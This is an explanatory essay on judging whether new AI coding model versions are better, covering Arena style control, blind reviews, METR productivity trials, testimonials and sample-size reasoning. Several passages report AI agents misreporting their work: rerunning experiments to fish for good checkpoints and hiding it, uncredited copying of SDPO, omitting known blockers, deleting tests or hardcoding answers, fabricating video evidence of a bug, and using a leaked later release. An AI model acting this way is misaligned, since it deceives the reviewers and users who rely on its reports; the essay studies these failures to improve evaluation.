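A new version can beat an old one in human votes by writing longer answers, even if it is no more accurate. In a hypothetical set of 100 votes, 20 are on pairs where only one answer is right and the voter notices, which gives each version 10 votes. In the other 80, the voter can't tell which answer is more accurate and picks the longer one 65% of the time, which gives the new version 52 more votes and the old version 28. The new version wins 62 to 38, a lead of about 85 rating points.

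Style control is a statistical adjustment for this. It adds the visible differences between the two answers to the formula:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_j \gamma_j z_j$$

The $\theta$ terms are the models' adjusted strengths. Each $z_j$ is a difference in style, such as how much longer A's answer is, and $\gamma_j$ measures how strongly voters respond to that difference. In the invented vote, 62% corresponds to log-odds of 0.49. If votes on many other pairs show that a length difference of this size adds 0.49 to the log-odds by itself, then $\theta_A-\theta_B$ is zero and the two versions get equal ratings.

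In August 2024, Arena began adjusting its ratings for length, headings, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest effect. The adjustment can overcorrect, because an answer may be longer for a good reason, such as handling both an empty file and a missing one. The four measures also don't capture a confident tone, flattery or a false statement that the code has passed its tests.

Tuning a model to appeal to voters can greatly affect its ranking. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which it had optimised for conversation, on Arena, and it reached second place. The version Meta released ranked about 32nd when it entered later. The two may have differed in more than style, but a developer who chose the released model because of the first ranking would have been badly misled.

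Votes on code are also limited because a voter who sees only a program's text doesn't know what happens when it runs. Arena's separate web development contest addresses this by letting voters click through both finished websites. A voter can then notice a dead button, but probably not that the site stores passwords unsafely or that its code would be hard to extend. A page can also win on looks. These votes are a reasonable way to test OpenAI's claim that interactive web design is a strength of the GPT-6.2 models, but they are poor evidence that a model can fix a difficult fault in a database.

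### Write-ups that hide failed work

A reviewer who can't easily check the work has to rely more on the model's account of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of how far such accounts can be trusted. Agents had to invent a language-model training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

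Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Yet both write-ups implied success. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their logs show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned these reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own.

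The write-ups also described the new methods in detail, although those methods did little. They barely acknowledged the earlier work that the methods were based on. Owen and Bye note that the texts were not directly untrue, so checking each sentence for accuracy would not have been enough. A reader needed the list of all the runs and a comparison with the existing method.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer version, got the highest score in the test, but Owen and Bye attribute most of that score to memory. Astra had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and it based its method on a partial copy of SDPO without mentioning this. On a leaderboard, its score would look like a clear gain over Sol on hard tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, also a newer version, tried to implement SDPO, gave up, and presented another change as its main novelty, though that change added little to its score.

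Polished engineering can also make work look more successful than it is. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes agents that spent six days and thousands of dollars of computing on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. These researchers knew the subjects unusually well, which made them good at spotting weak research, though they may also have favoured their own approach. Someone who checked only whether the programs ran would have judged the results much more favourably.

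A newer model can report its work less honestly than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, includes a section on "blocker deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the report's overview, which states that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The overview does not give the size of the increase or single out coding. It adds that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If models report more carefully when they recognise a test, their reports in ordinary use could be worse than the results suggest.

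Such omissions look like progress to anyone who compares versions by their summaries. Suppose an old and a new version each fail 40 of 100 tasks, but 30 of the old version's failures appear in its summaries and only 20 of the new version's do. A manager who relies on the summaries would see successes rise from 70 to 80, a gain that comes entirely from unreported failures.

### A review that resists fluent writing

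A team can guard against these effects by controlling what reviewers see and when. Before anyone looks at the models' work, an engineer writes down what a correct change must do, what it must not break and which flaws would block a merge. In the web shop example, that list would include the back button. Writing the list first also prevents reviewers from adjusting their standards to fit an answer they like.

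Both versions then attempt the same tasks in the same harness. Someone who won't be reviewing removes the model names, summaries and commit messages (the notes attached to saved changes), and gives each change a random label. Code comments should stay, because future programmers will need to read them. An automatic formatter can remove spacing differences that might identify a model. After the review, the organiser can ask reviewers to guess which version wrote each change. If they guess right much more than half the time, the review was not really blind.

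Reviewers should run the code and record the results before they read it, so that they are less likely to mistake well-written code for working code. They should then read the change, decide whether they would merge it, and give one main reason if they reject it. METR's three categories of rejection reasons are enough to distinguish a model version that solves more problems from one that writes tidier code.

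The same reviewer will often see both versions' work on a task, and seeing one can influence how they judge the other. METR spread its reviews over several waves, with no task appearing twice in a wave, and found no sign that earlier reviews made maintainers harsher or more lenient. Mixing in some human-written changes shows how strict the reviewers are. If they reject about a third of good work, as METR's did, a true 15-point difference in the share of mergeable changes will look like about 10 points.

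Small reviews can miss useful improvements. By the usual sample-size formula, a team needs to review about 290 changes per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the merge rate from 20% to 30%, if each version works on different tasks. Using the same tasks should reduce that number, but a team that can do only 30 reviews should look mainly at which problems each version solved and treat the merge rate as a rough guide.

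A second round of review can address METR's caveat about revision. Each version receives the reviewer's objections to its change and gets one chance to respond, under the same spending limit. If the new version's lead in merge rate disappears after this round, its advantage was mostly a better first draft, which still saves reviewers time.

Reviewers read the summaries last, once they know what works, so they can check each summary against their own record and count the failures it leaves out. Scoring the reporting separately shows whether a new version is more honest about its failures or only better at describing its work.

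## Practitioners' reports and developers' estimates of their own gains

Few teams run reviews that careful. Most developers judge a new model by how much faster or easier their work feels, but a randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before the study, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

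The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and is out of date. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026. The 39-point gap between developers' estimates and their measured results still matters because it concerns how people judge their own work. METR knows of no other study that measured people's gains and asked the same people to estimate them, so the gap may have changed since.

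The trial compared working with AI to working without it, not one model version with another. If developers overrated every model by the same amount, they could still rank two models correctly. But the difference between successive versions is usually much smaller than the difference between having AI and not having it, so even slightly inconsistent judgements could hide a real improvement or suggest one that didn't happen.

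### The second trial and the missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

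The later estimates point towards a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI tended to be missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they did not submit some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Leaving out tasks where AI saves 90% of the time lowers the measured average gain.

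METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but it can't say by how much.

TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall. The speedup was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers may therefore have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. This evidence is thin, though, because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly to bring out a large difference and gave no error margins. TFD also estimated an overall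 speedup of roughly 20%, assuming that half of the relevant work was missing from the data and that AI helped with it about as much as in the best cases observed.

### What developers say when asked

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

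People can work faster with AI without producing proportionally more value, because AI changes which tasks they choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed one. A new model version can likewise seem to help more than it does if it makes a new kind of minor task easy but doesn't help with the hard problem holding up the project.

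Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time, far more than the 4% to 18% in METR's second trial. Some of the difference may be real, since the trial missed many tasks with large savings. But METR also has reasons to think that people overestimate their gains. It examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

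One survey question touches on progress over time. The median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. But respondents gave both figures in the same survey, so anyone who believed models had improved a lot would naturally give a lower figure for the earlier date. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents also may not be typical.

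### Why a single report says little about a new version

The developers in METR's trials at least recorded their times, and the trials randomly assigned when they used AI. People who post about a new release typically report that it fixed a bug the old version couldn't, but not how many attempts each version had or what the new one got wrong.

The task has often changed too. By the time the new model arrives, the developer may understand the bug better, describe it more clearly and know which explanations the old model's failed attempts ruled out. Unlike a blind reviewer, the developer also knows which model is running and may give a promising new one more chances.

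The harness or the service can change along with the model, and some early reviewers of GPT-6.2 apparently tested a version that customers never received. A friendlier manner can also make a model seem more capable. *A Bear Case*, an essay sceptical of fast AI progress, argues that this happened with an upgrade to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which people said felt much smarter although only its personality seemed to have improved. That is one writer's guess, but votes on Arena also show that people can prefer answers for reasons other than accuracy.

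Striking stories also spread more widely than dull ones. Suppose 1,000 developers each try an old and a new version once on a difficult bug, and the versions are equally good, each with a 10% chance of fixing a given bug. On average, 90 developers will see the new version succeed where the old one failed, and another 90 will see the reverse. Around a launch, the first 90 have exciting news to share, and all their stories are true. Companies select further when they choose which customers to quote.

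### Retesting a list of old failures

Many developers save the problems a model fails on and try them again when a new version comes out. This has the same flaw as testing a new version only on benchmark tasks that the old one failed: some of those failures were just bad luck. Suppose a developer has given the old model 100 tasks, once each:

| Tasks | Old model's chance per attempt | Expected failures | Failures the same model would solve on a rerun |
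|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 5 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 50% | 15 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| All 100 | – | 40 | 12 |

The developer saves 40 tasks that the model failed. If the company then released the same model under a new name, the model would solve 12 of them, an apparent improvement of 30%. If the developer gave the model up to three attempts at each task, it would solve about 18, or 45%.

Saving only the tasks that the old model failed three times in a row reduces the problem considerably. The list would shrink to about 24 tasks, and the old model would solve about 8% of them if it tried again.

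Shipper and Parrott (2026) reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 for the publication Every in *Vibe Check* and highlighted an iPhone app task that it solved after Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex had both failed. If each model had a 30% chance of solving the task in a single attempt, there would be about a 15% chance that only Opus 4.6 succeeded. The result is mild evidence that Opus 4.6 was better at that task, but results on many tasks would be needed to support their broader verdict that it was the best coding model they had tested.

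### How many tasks a user would need

Suppose a new version really does raise a developer's success rate from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, with different tasks for each version, the developer needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85\times(0.25+0.24)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

independent tasks per version. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, 1.96 sets the significance level, and 0.842 sets the chance of detection. At five substantial tasks a day, that is 77 working days with each version. GPT-6.2 Sol came out only about seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol.

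Suppose a new version solves ten percentage points more tasks than the old one, and each developer tries 20 tasks on each version. About one developer in five would see the new version solve fewer tasks than the old one, and another one in ten would see a tie. Honest, careful developers will therefore often disagree about whether the new version is better, even if they all do the same kind of work.

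Large gains are much easier to notice. By the same formula, a rise from 10% to 60% takes only about 11 tasks per version to detect, although the formula is rough for such small samples. If a team's hardest bugs suddenly start getting fixed, something has probably changed, but the team still has to check whether the cause was the model, a new harness or a larger budget.

### A security startup that saw little progress

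A company that runs the same internal benchmark on every release has better evidence than someone relying on memory. In March 2025, a startup whose software scans code for security flaws reported on the forum LessWrong that recent models had barely helped. *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, a record of the discussion that followed, quotes the startup's main finding that switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had greatly improved results on its benchmark, and that Sonnet's October 2024 update had improved them slightly. No other new model had made a significant difference to the benchmark results or to the developers' ability to find bugs.

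The discussion showed some limits of this evidence. The startup had said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately began to saturate its benchmark, which would have left later models less room to improve. Another developer of security tools had seen the same pattern but didn't know whether OpenAI's reasoning models were weak at the job or just needed different prompts. The post's author later said that its wording had exaggerated the problem and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better, but by less than hoped. An evaluator at OpenAI replied that progress had been narrow, with overwhelming evidence of gains in mathematics and tightly defined coding tasks but weaker evidence for broader work.

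By March 2026, a reader was asking whether the startup still held its view. One commenter in the thread, who searches for software vulnerabilities, called the situation "completely different" and the flaws that the latest Codex models were finding "crazy". Another said that several friends who audit code had noticed a similar jump. Neither commenter gave counts, so their reports are weaker evidence than the original post.

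Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 security benchmarks into one index, on which Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a flaw. Some people had reported that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because they were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early internal version of Mythos, which was considerably weaker than the version partners received in April.

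Epoch AI is less sure about Mythos's effect on finding flaws, which was the startup's task. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase may be partly due to spending, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits to help organisations look for flaws. Older models might also have found many of them with that much spending.

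The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows how hard it is to interpret a single result. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl's code and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced than earlier tools. Walker (2026) uses this result in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test* to argue that the harness matters more than the model. ZeroPath is the startup behind the 2025 post. A researcher had used its scanner and others on curl in late 2025, which led to nearly 170 fixes.

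But Mythos could find only flaws that the earlier scanners had missed. If two equally good scanners search the same code in turn, the first will find most of what either can find. The curl result suggests that earlier tools were already good at finding flaws, but it doesn't show that ZeroPath's scanner is better than Mythos.

Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning products, ran a more useful comparison in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. It gave older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing two bugs that Mythos had found, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. None identified either bug over several trials, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. Most anecdotes don't include such a test of older models on the same problem. The comparison favours Mythos because Semgrep chose bugs that Mythos had already found,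 just as testing a new version on its predecessor's failures favours the new version. Even so, the older models' repeated failures when given the location are good evidence that Mythos could do something they rarely could.

### Conflicting accounts of Astra

Reports on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, ranged from enthusiastic to despairing. The newsletter Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens during early access and called Astra one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Its writers built about a dozen tools, including replacements for four paid products, and often had 20 to 50 agents working in parallel. They don't say how many attempts failed. They chose to write about Astra rather than its rivals because OpenAI had given them the most generous trial limits, and they expected similar models to work similarly.

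*Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a far less successful project. The programmer Armin Ronacher asked Astra to add new features to the Python language and let it organise the work itself. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, it had delivered "absolutely nothing of value". The code samples he prints include functions that refer to one another by unexplained numbers and tests with hardly any spacing. Astra also edited files through cramped, improvised scripts instead of the harness's editing tool, which made its changes almost impossible to follow as they happened.

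These accounts are compatible. Latent Space mostly had Astra build new software, where it could choose its own design, while Ronacher had it change the core of a large, old codebase with strict conventions. Ronacher made one long attempt and didn't give the same project to an older model, so the outcome doesn't show that Astra was worse than its predecessor. The code samples are stronger evidence than the outcome because readers can judge them directly. Ronacher had not seen this behaviour in earlier OpenAI models but later saw it again when using Astra for ordinary programming.

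Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, considers Astra a level above the rest but adds, "I did not benchmark it." Jozefiak cares about how often the user has to correct the model before the work is usable. This is a good measure, but the article gives no count of corrections. The verdict also reflects how much work each subscription allows. Jozefiak attributes half of Astra's apparent advantage in usage limits to OpenAI's plan and half to the model's lower token use. A more generous plan may be a good reason to switch, but it doesn't make the model better at solving problems.

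Parrott's review for Every recommends Astra for writing, consulting work and visual prototypes, but Claude Fable 5.1 for a complicated product. This is consistent with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on a broad set of tests and puts Astra ahead overall but Fable 5.1 ahead on software engineering. The review therefore deserves more weight than enthusiasm or disappointment alone.

GPT-6.2 Astra divided its users again in November. Keverenge reports that early testers praised it for spotting problems other models had missed, but one of them spent days on coding improvements that left a project performing worse. Mowshowitz found that most feedback was negative and says the model can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. If that description is right, users who write precise specifications could see a clear improvement while those who write vague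 requests see a decline.

Kan and colleagues dismiss much of the social media criticism of GPT-6.2 Astra as a reaction to how unpleasant the model is to work with, and argue that most of its critics don't have problems hard enough to test it. On their own benchmark, GDPx, which has 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design and finance, Astra came first with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. But they also call it bad at software engineering, and it scored about the same as its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index. Developers who complained about its coding may therefore have been right.

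### What practitioners notice first

Practitioners are good at finding failures that nobody has thought to test for. In the 2025 LessWrong discussion, one user complained that Claude Code, apparently running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept cheating by deleting tests or replacing a function with a fixed answer, and never mentioned this in its summaries. This report showed evaluators what to look for, but not how common the problem was. Later audits measured related behaviour on a large scale.

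*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* gives a more elaborate example. A programmer asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug in a user interface. Codex named several wrong changes, then a plausible one, and said a test had confirmed it. When the programmer asked for proof, Codex made a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Checking by hand, the programmer found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. A benchmark that checks only the final patch would record a wrong answer but miss the fabricated evidence, which could waste days of a team's time.

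Reports like these also show needs that benchmarks leave out. Ronacher wanted to follow an agent's edits as they happened, and Jozefiak didn't want to explain the same thing in every session. But readers need to know a user's standards to interpret that user's report. The programmer in the Codex story looked into why some people rave about AI-written tests and found that those people had previously done almost no testing. People with higher standards rated the same kind of tests between worthless and marginally useful.

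A single report can also show that a model can fix a particular bug, if a reliable test confirms the fix. Failures are less conclusive, because a model that fails 20 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 14%. To learn whether the ability is new, the user has to give the old version of the model the same starting code, instructions and number of attempts.

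## Customer case studies and companies' own trials

Launch announcements usually quote customers who tried the model early. These customers often have more resources for testing it than a lone developer does, including paid engineers, real work and sometimes a private benchmark. But a quotation of two or three sentences leaves out most of what their tests found.

To judge from a case study whether a new version is better, a reader needs to know which older version the customer compared it with, how many tasks both versions attempted, how hard the tasks were, what counted as success, how many attempts failed and what the attempts cost. It also helps to know who chose the tasks and whether the customer sells a product built on the model.

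### Quotations in OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements

In September, OpenAI quoted four business customers in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra:

| Customer | Older version named | Work described | Figures | Main kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition (coding agents) | None | An internal testing benchmark | None | Style: clearer videos and reports |
| Jane Street (trading) | GPT-5.6 Sol, for trading evaluations | Internal coding benchmarks | None | Reliability and style: fewer revisions, clearer messages |
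| Harvey (legal software) | GPT-5.6 Sol | "Complex legal tasks" | None | Quality of legal judgement |
| Higgsfield AI (creative tools) | None | Its most complex workflows | Up to 20% fewer tokens | Price |

None of the four reports the number of tasks, defines success or gives an example of a failure. Higgsfield gives the only figure, "up to 20%", which would still be true if the saving on most jobs were 2%.

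Jane Street's quotation is the most relevant to software engineering. John Crepezzi, who works on the firm's AI assistants, reports that Astra achieved state-of-the-art results on its coding benchmarks, though a lead of half a point would be enough to qualify. He names GPT-5.6 Sol only when discussing "trading intuition". He also says Astra's code needs less iteration to reach production quality, which would save engineers time, but he doesn't give the average number of revisions for each version. Neither he nor Cognition's Silas Alberti mentions a problem that Astra solved and Sol could not.

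OpenAI's results table is more useful because it gives both versions' scores. On internal database migration tasks, the score rose from 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63.9% for Astra, while on DeepSWE it rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%. The larger gain is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the number of migration tasks or explain how it graded them. In the same table, Claude Opus 5 scores 68.1 on Artificial Analysis' coding index and Astra scores 67.0, which is evidence against the claim that Astra is the best model for software engineering. Lee also later placed Astra behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software.

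Astra scored 5.8 points higher than Sol on the main set of FrontierCode, which tests whether a maintainer would accept a change. Some of that gain may come from extra instructions. In a footnote that applies only to Astra's scores, OpenAI says it told the model to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary files. The instructions ended with "The goal is clean, mergeable code." OpenAI says they resemble part of what Astra receives in Codex, so Codex users may benefit too, but Sol might also have improved with the same instructions.

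Anthropic's November announcement covered Claude Fable 5.2 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement's main claims about Fable, which concern price, speed and style. According to Willison, Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor. It also produces output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, and testers found that it communicates more clearly.

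According to Mowshowitz, the first group of customer testimonials describes Mythos 5.2 solving problems and finding issues that other models do not. This suggests the model can handle harder tasks, but "other models" may not include the previous Mythos, and a customer who tried each model once could truthfully make the same claim. Mowshowitz also regards the testimonials as AI-written. If they are, their fluency doesn't show how carefully the customers tested the model.

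When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol in November, it said that many of its employees use Sol as their default model, according to Newsroom America. People choose a default for many reasons, including speed and usage limits, so this is better evidence that Sol is convenient than that it can fix harder bugs.

### How a vendor ends up with good stories

A vendor can mislead by quoting only its best customer results, even if the customers are honest and the results are accurate. Suppose it gives 40 customers early access to a new version that is exactly as good as the old one. Each customer tries 50 different tasks on each version, and both versions solve half of them on average. By chance, a customer's measured gain will typically differ from zero by about ten percentage points. If the vendor quotes only the four customers with the largest gains, those gains will average about 17 points.

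Customers also have reasons to praise a model. Cognition put Astra into its product, Devin, on launch day, so praise for the model also advertises Devin. Harvey's quotation comes from early testing, and early testers may have a different build or higher usage limits than later customers get. A company whose pilot fails usually stops using the model. Neither it nor the vendor gains much by publishing the result, so readers rarely learn what share of pilots fail.

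In its section on scientific discovery, the same announcement quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." In October, Burnham and two colleagues published a trial of Astra on Epoch AI's own work, and every piece of work it produced would have needed revision or rejection. Both statements can be true, because a model can transform mathematics and still do office work poorly. But a manager who saw only the launch quotation wouldn't have known how Astra did in the trial.

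### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The trials grew out of an experiment by researcher Anson Ho. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work, testing AI on them and retesting as models improve. The agents failed all of his tasks.

Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, even though the six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. Hong published these latest results on November 17, 2026.

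In the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, Mantell and Stewart describe the October round, which tested six earlier models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

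Epoch AI graded the models' work with rubrics, which list the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to taking over the tasks, since the models may have met mostly the easier requirements.

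Two of the failures show what the remaining 35% can include. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who checked only that the experiment ran and the report read well could have accepted this false conclusion. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart cluttered with too much information.

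Little of this is software engineering. Only one of the five areas, building interactive data tools, is mainly programming, though other tasks also involved code. Epoch AI's *Researcher, Evaluations*, a job advertisement for someone to lead this kind of evaluation, describes the focus as messy office work rather than programming ability. In October, the leading models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. The overall result is therefore not a reliable measure of how well models fix bugs.

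The November verdict also doesn't measure progress between versions. A model would fall short whether it had risen from 65% to 90% or not improved at all. To measure progress, Epoch AI would need to compare the versions' rubric scores on the same tasks under the same conditions. Even then, with 11 tasks and one attempt at each, it could detect only a large improvement.

Updating the task list can also hide progress. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it had kept the task, given Fable 5.1 full marks on it and weighted all 12 tasks equally, the model's average would have been about 68%. The removal may be better evidence of usefulness than the average, since Epoch AI changed its own workflow. A count of how often earlier versions failed at the same chart would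 have shown whether the ability was new.

### Customers' private benchmarks

Cursor has a more specialised test, CursorBench. Jain says that Cursor prefers benchmarks built from non-public code, where agents can use their tools as they would in real work without finding a published fix.

Jain doesn't say how Cursor chooses CursorBench's tasks, how many there are or how it grades them. The benchmark may be very useful to Cursor, but for outsiders a score on it is little better evidence than a testimonial. The same is true of the internal benchmarks that Jane Street and Cognition mention.

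### A trial that a company can run

A company can avoid most of these problems by testing the two versions on its own past work:

1. Choose tasks by a written rule before looking at any model's results, for example a random 60 of all bugs that took an engineer at least two hours in the past six months. Closed tickets leave out bugs that nobody could fix, so add open ones if the team can reliably recognise a fix.
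2. Restore the code to its state before each fix. Remove later history, and block access to ticket comments, internal chat and newer releases that could reveal the answer. Write down what a correct change must do, and check that the ticket contains enough information to do it.
3. Run the old version five times on each task and group the tasks by how often it succeeds. Use these runs only for grouping, because some of the failures will be bad luck.
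4. Fix the harness, effort setting, speed tier and limits on cost and time. Count a run that hits a limit as a failure. If the vendor recommends a new harness, test it as a separate comparison.
5. Run both versions afresh, several times per task, and alternate between them so that a change in the service doesn't affect only one.
6. Have engineers judge the changes without knowing which version wrote them. Afterwards, read the records of surprising successes to see how the model reached the answer.
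7. Report success, cost and time for each group, including the tasks that neither version solved.

The team should also decide in advance what result would justify switching. Otherwise, if the average is disappointing, people will be tempted to look for the one group in which the new version did well.

### From an invented task set to a decision

Suppose a company that makes hospital scheduling software follows these steps with 60 bugs. It allows $15 and one hour per attempt. An attempt succeeds if the change passes the tests and a reviewer agrees that it fixes the bug without breaking anything.

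While reading the records, an engineer notices that the new version solved one of the hardest bugs five times out of five by downloading a later release of the company's own software package. The team blocks the download and reruns that bug with both versions, and neither solves it. These are the results after that correction:

| Old version's successes in the grouping runs | Tasks | Old version, fresh runs | New version, fresh runs | Old, average cost and time | New, average cost and time |
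|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 of 5 | 30 | 135 of 150 (90%) | 138 of 150 (92%) | $3, 12 min | $5, 10 min |
| 1 to 3 of 5 | 18 | 36 of 90 (40%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | $5, 20 min | $8, 17 min |
| 0 of 5 | 12 | 3 of 60 (5%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | $8, 35 min | $9, 31 min |
| All | 60 | 174 of 300 (58%) | 198 of 300 (66%) | $4.60, 19 min | $6.70, 16 min |

The overall gain of 8 points combines very different changes across the groups. On the easiest group, three extra successes in 150 runs could easily be luck. On the middle group, the new version succeeds more often per attempt but costs more per solved task ($16.00 versus $12.50), so retrying with the old version might work just as well.

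In the hardest group, all 15 of the new version's successes came from four bugs. It fixed two of them in all five runs, while the old version failed all ten of its attempts at each, counting the runs used to group the bugs. If the versions were equally good at one of these two bugs and fixed it five times in the ten fresh runs, the chance that all five fixes came from the new version would be 1 in 252. The old version also fixed each of the other two bugs once or twice, so the improvement there may only be better reliability. Neither version fixed the remaining eight bugs in the group.

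Across all tasks, the new version costs $2.10 more per attempt and fails 8 percentage points less often, so switching saves money if a failed attempt wastes more than about $26 of an engineer's time. For the easiest group of tasks, the break-even point is $100, assuming the two-point gain is real. For the other two groups combined, it is about $16.

The company estimates that each failure costs it $50. Its engineers can recognise most routine bugs when they arrive, so they use the old version for those and the new one for everything else. If they had relied on a single average, they would have switched completely and paid more for routine work with no clear benefit.

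The trial is affordable, at about $4,800 for the grouping runs and the fresh runs together, but it also takes engineers' time. If 400 changes from the fresh runs pass the tests and each takes ten minutes to review, the engineers spend about 67 hours on them. A smaller team could review one randomly chosen passing change per task and version, which is at most 120 changes, or 20 hours.

### When a case study is strong evidence

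A single case study can be convincing if it describes a specific result that others can check and that the older model repeatedly failed to produce under the same conditions. Published case studies usually meet only part of this standard.

One result in the GPT-6 Astra announcement is a mathematical proof, which other mathematicians can check in full. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that figure to 240. OpenAI's published proof, found with Astra's help, lowers it to 186. The proof shows what people working with Astra could do, but OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same problem and the same help.

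A security test in the announcement does compare Astra with the older model, Sol. OpenAI asked both to write working attacks for software flaws from the previous three months, which limits how much either could have learned about them in training. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers, who can confirm whether they are real. To show that Sol could not have done the same, OpenAI would need to publish how many times Sol tried the same targets, with what budget, and whether it found either flaw.

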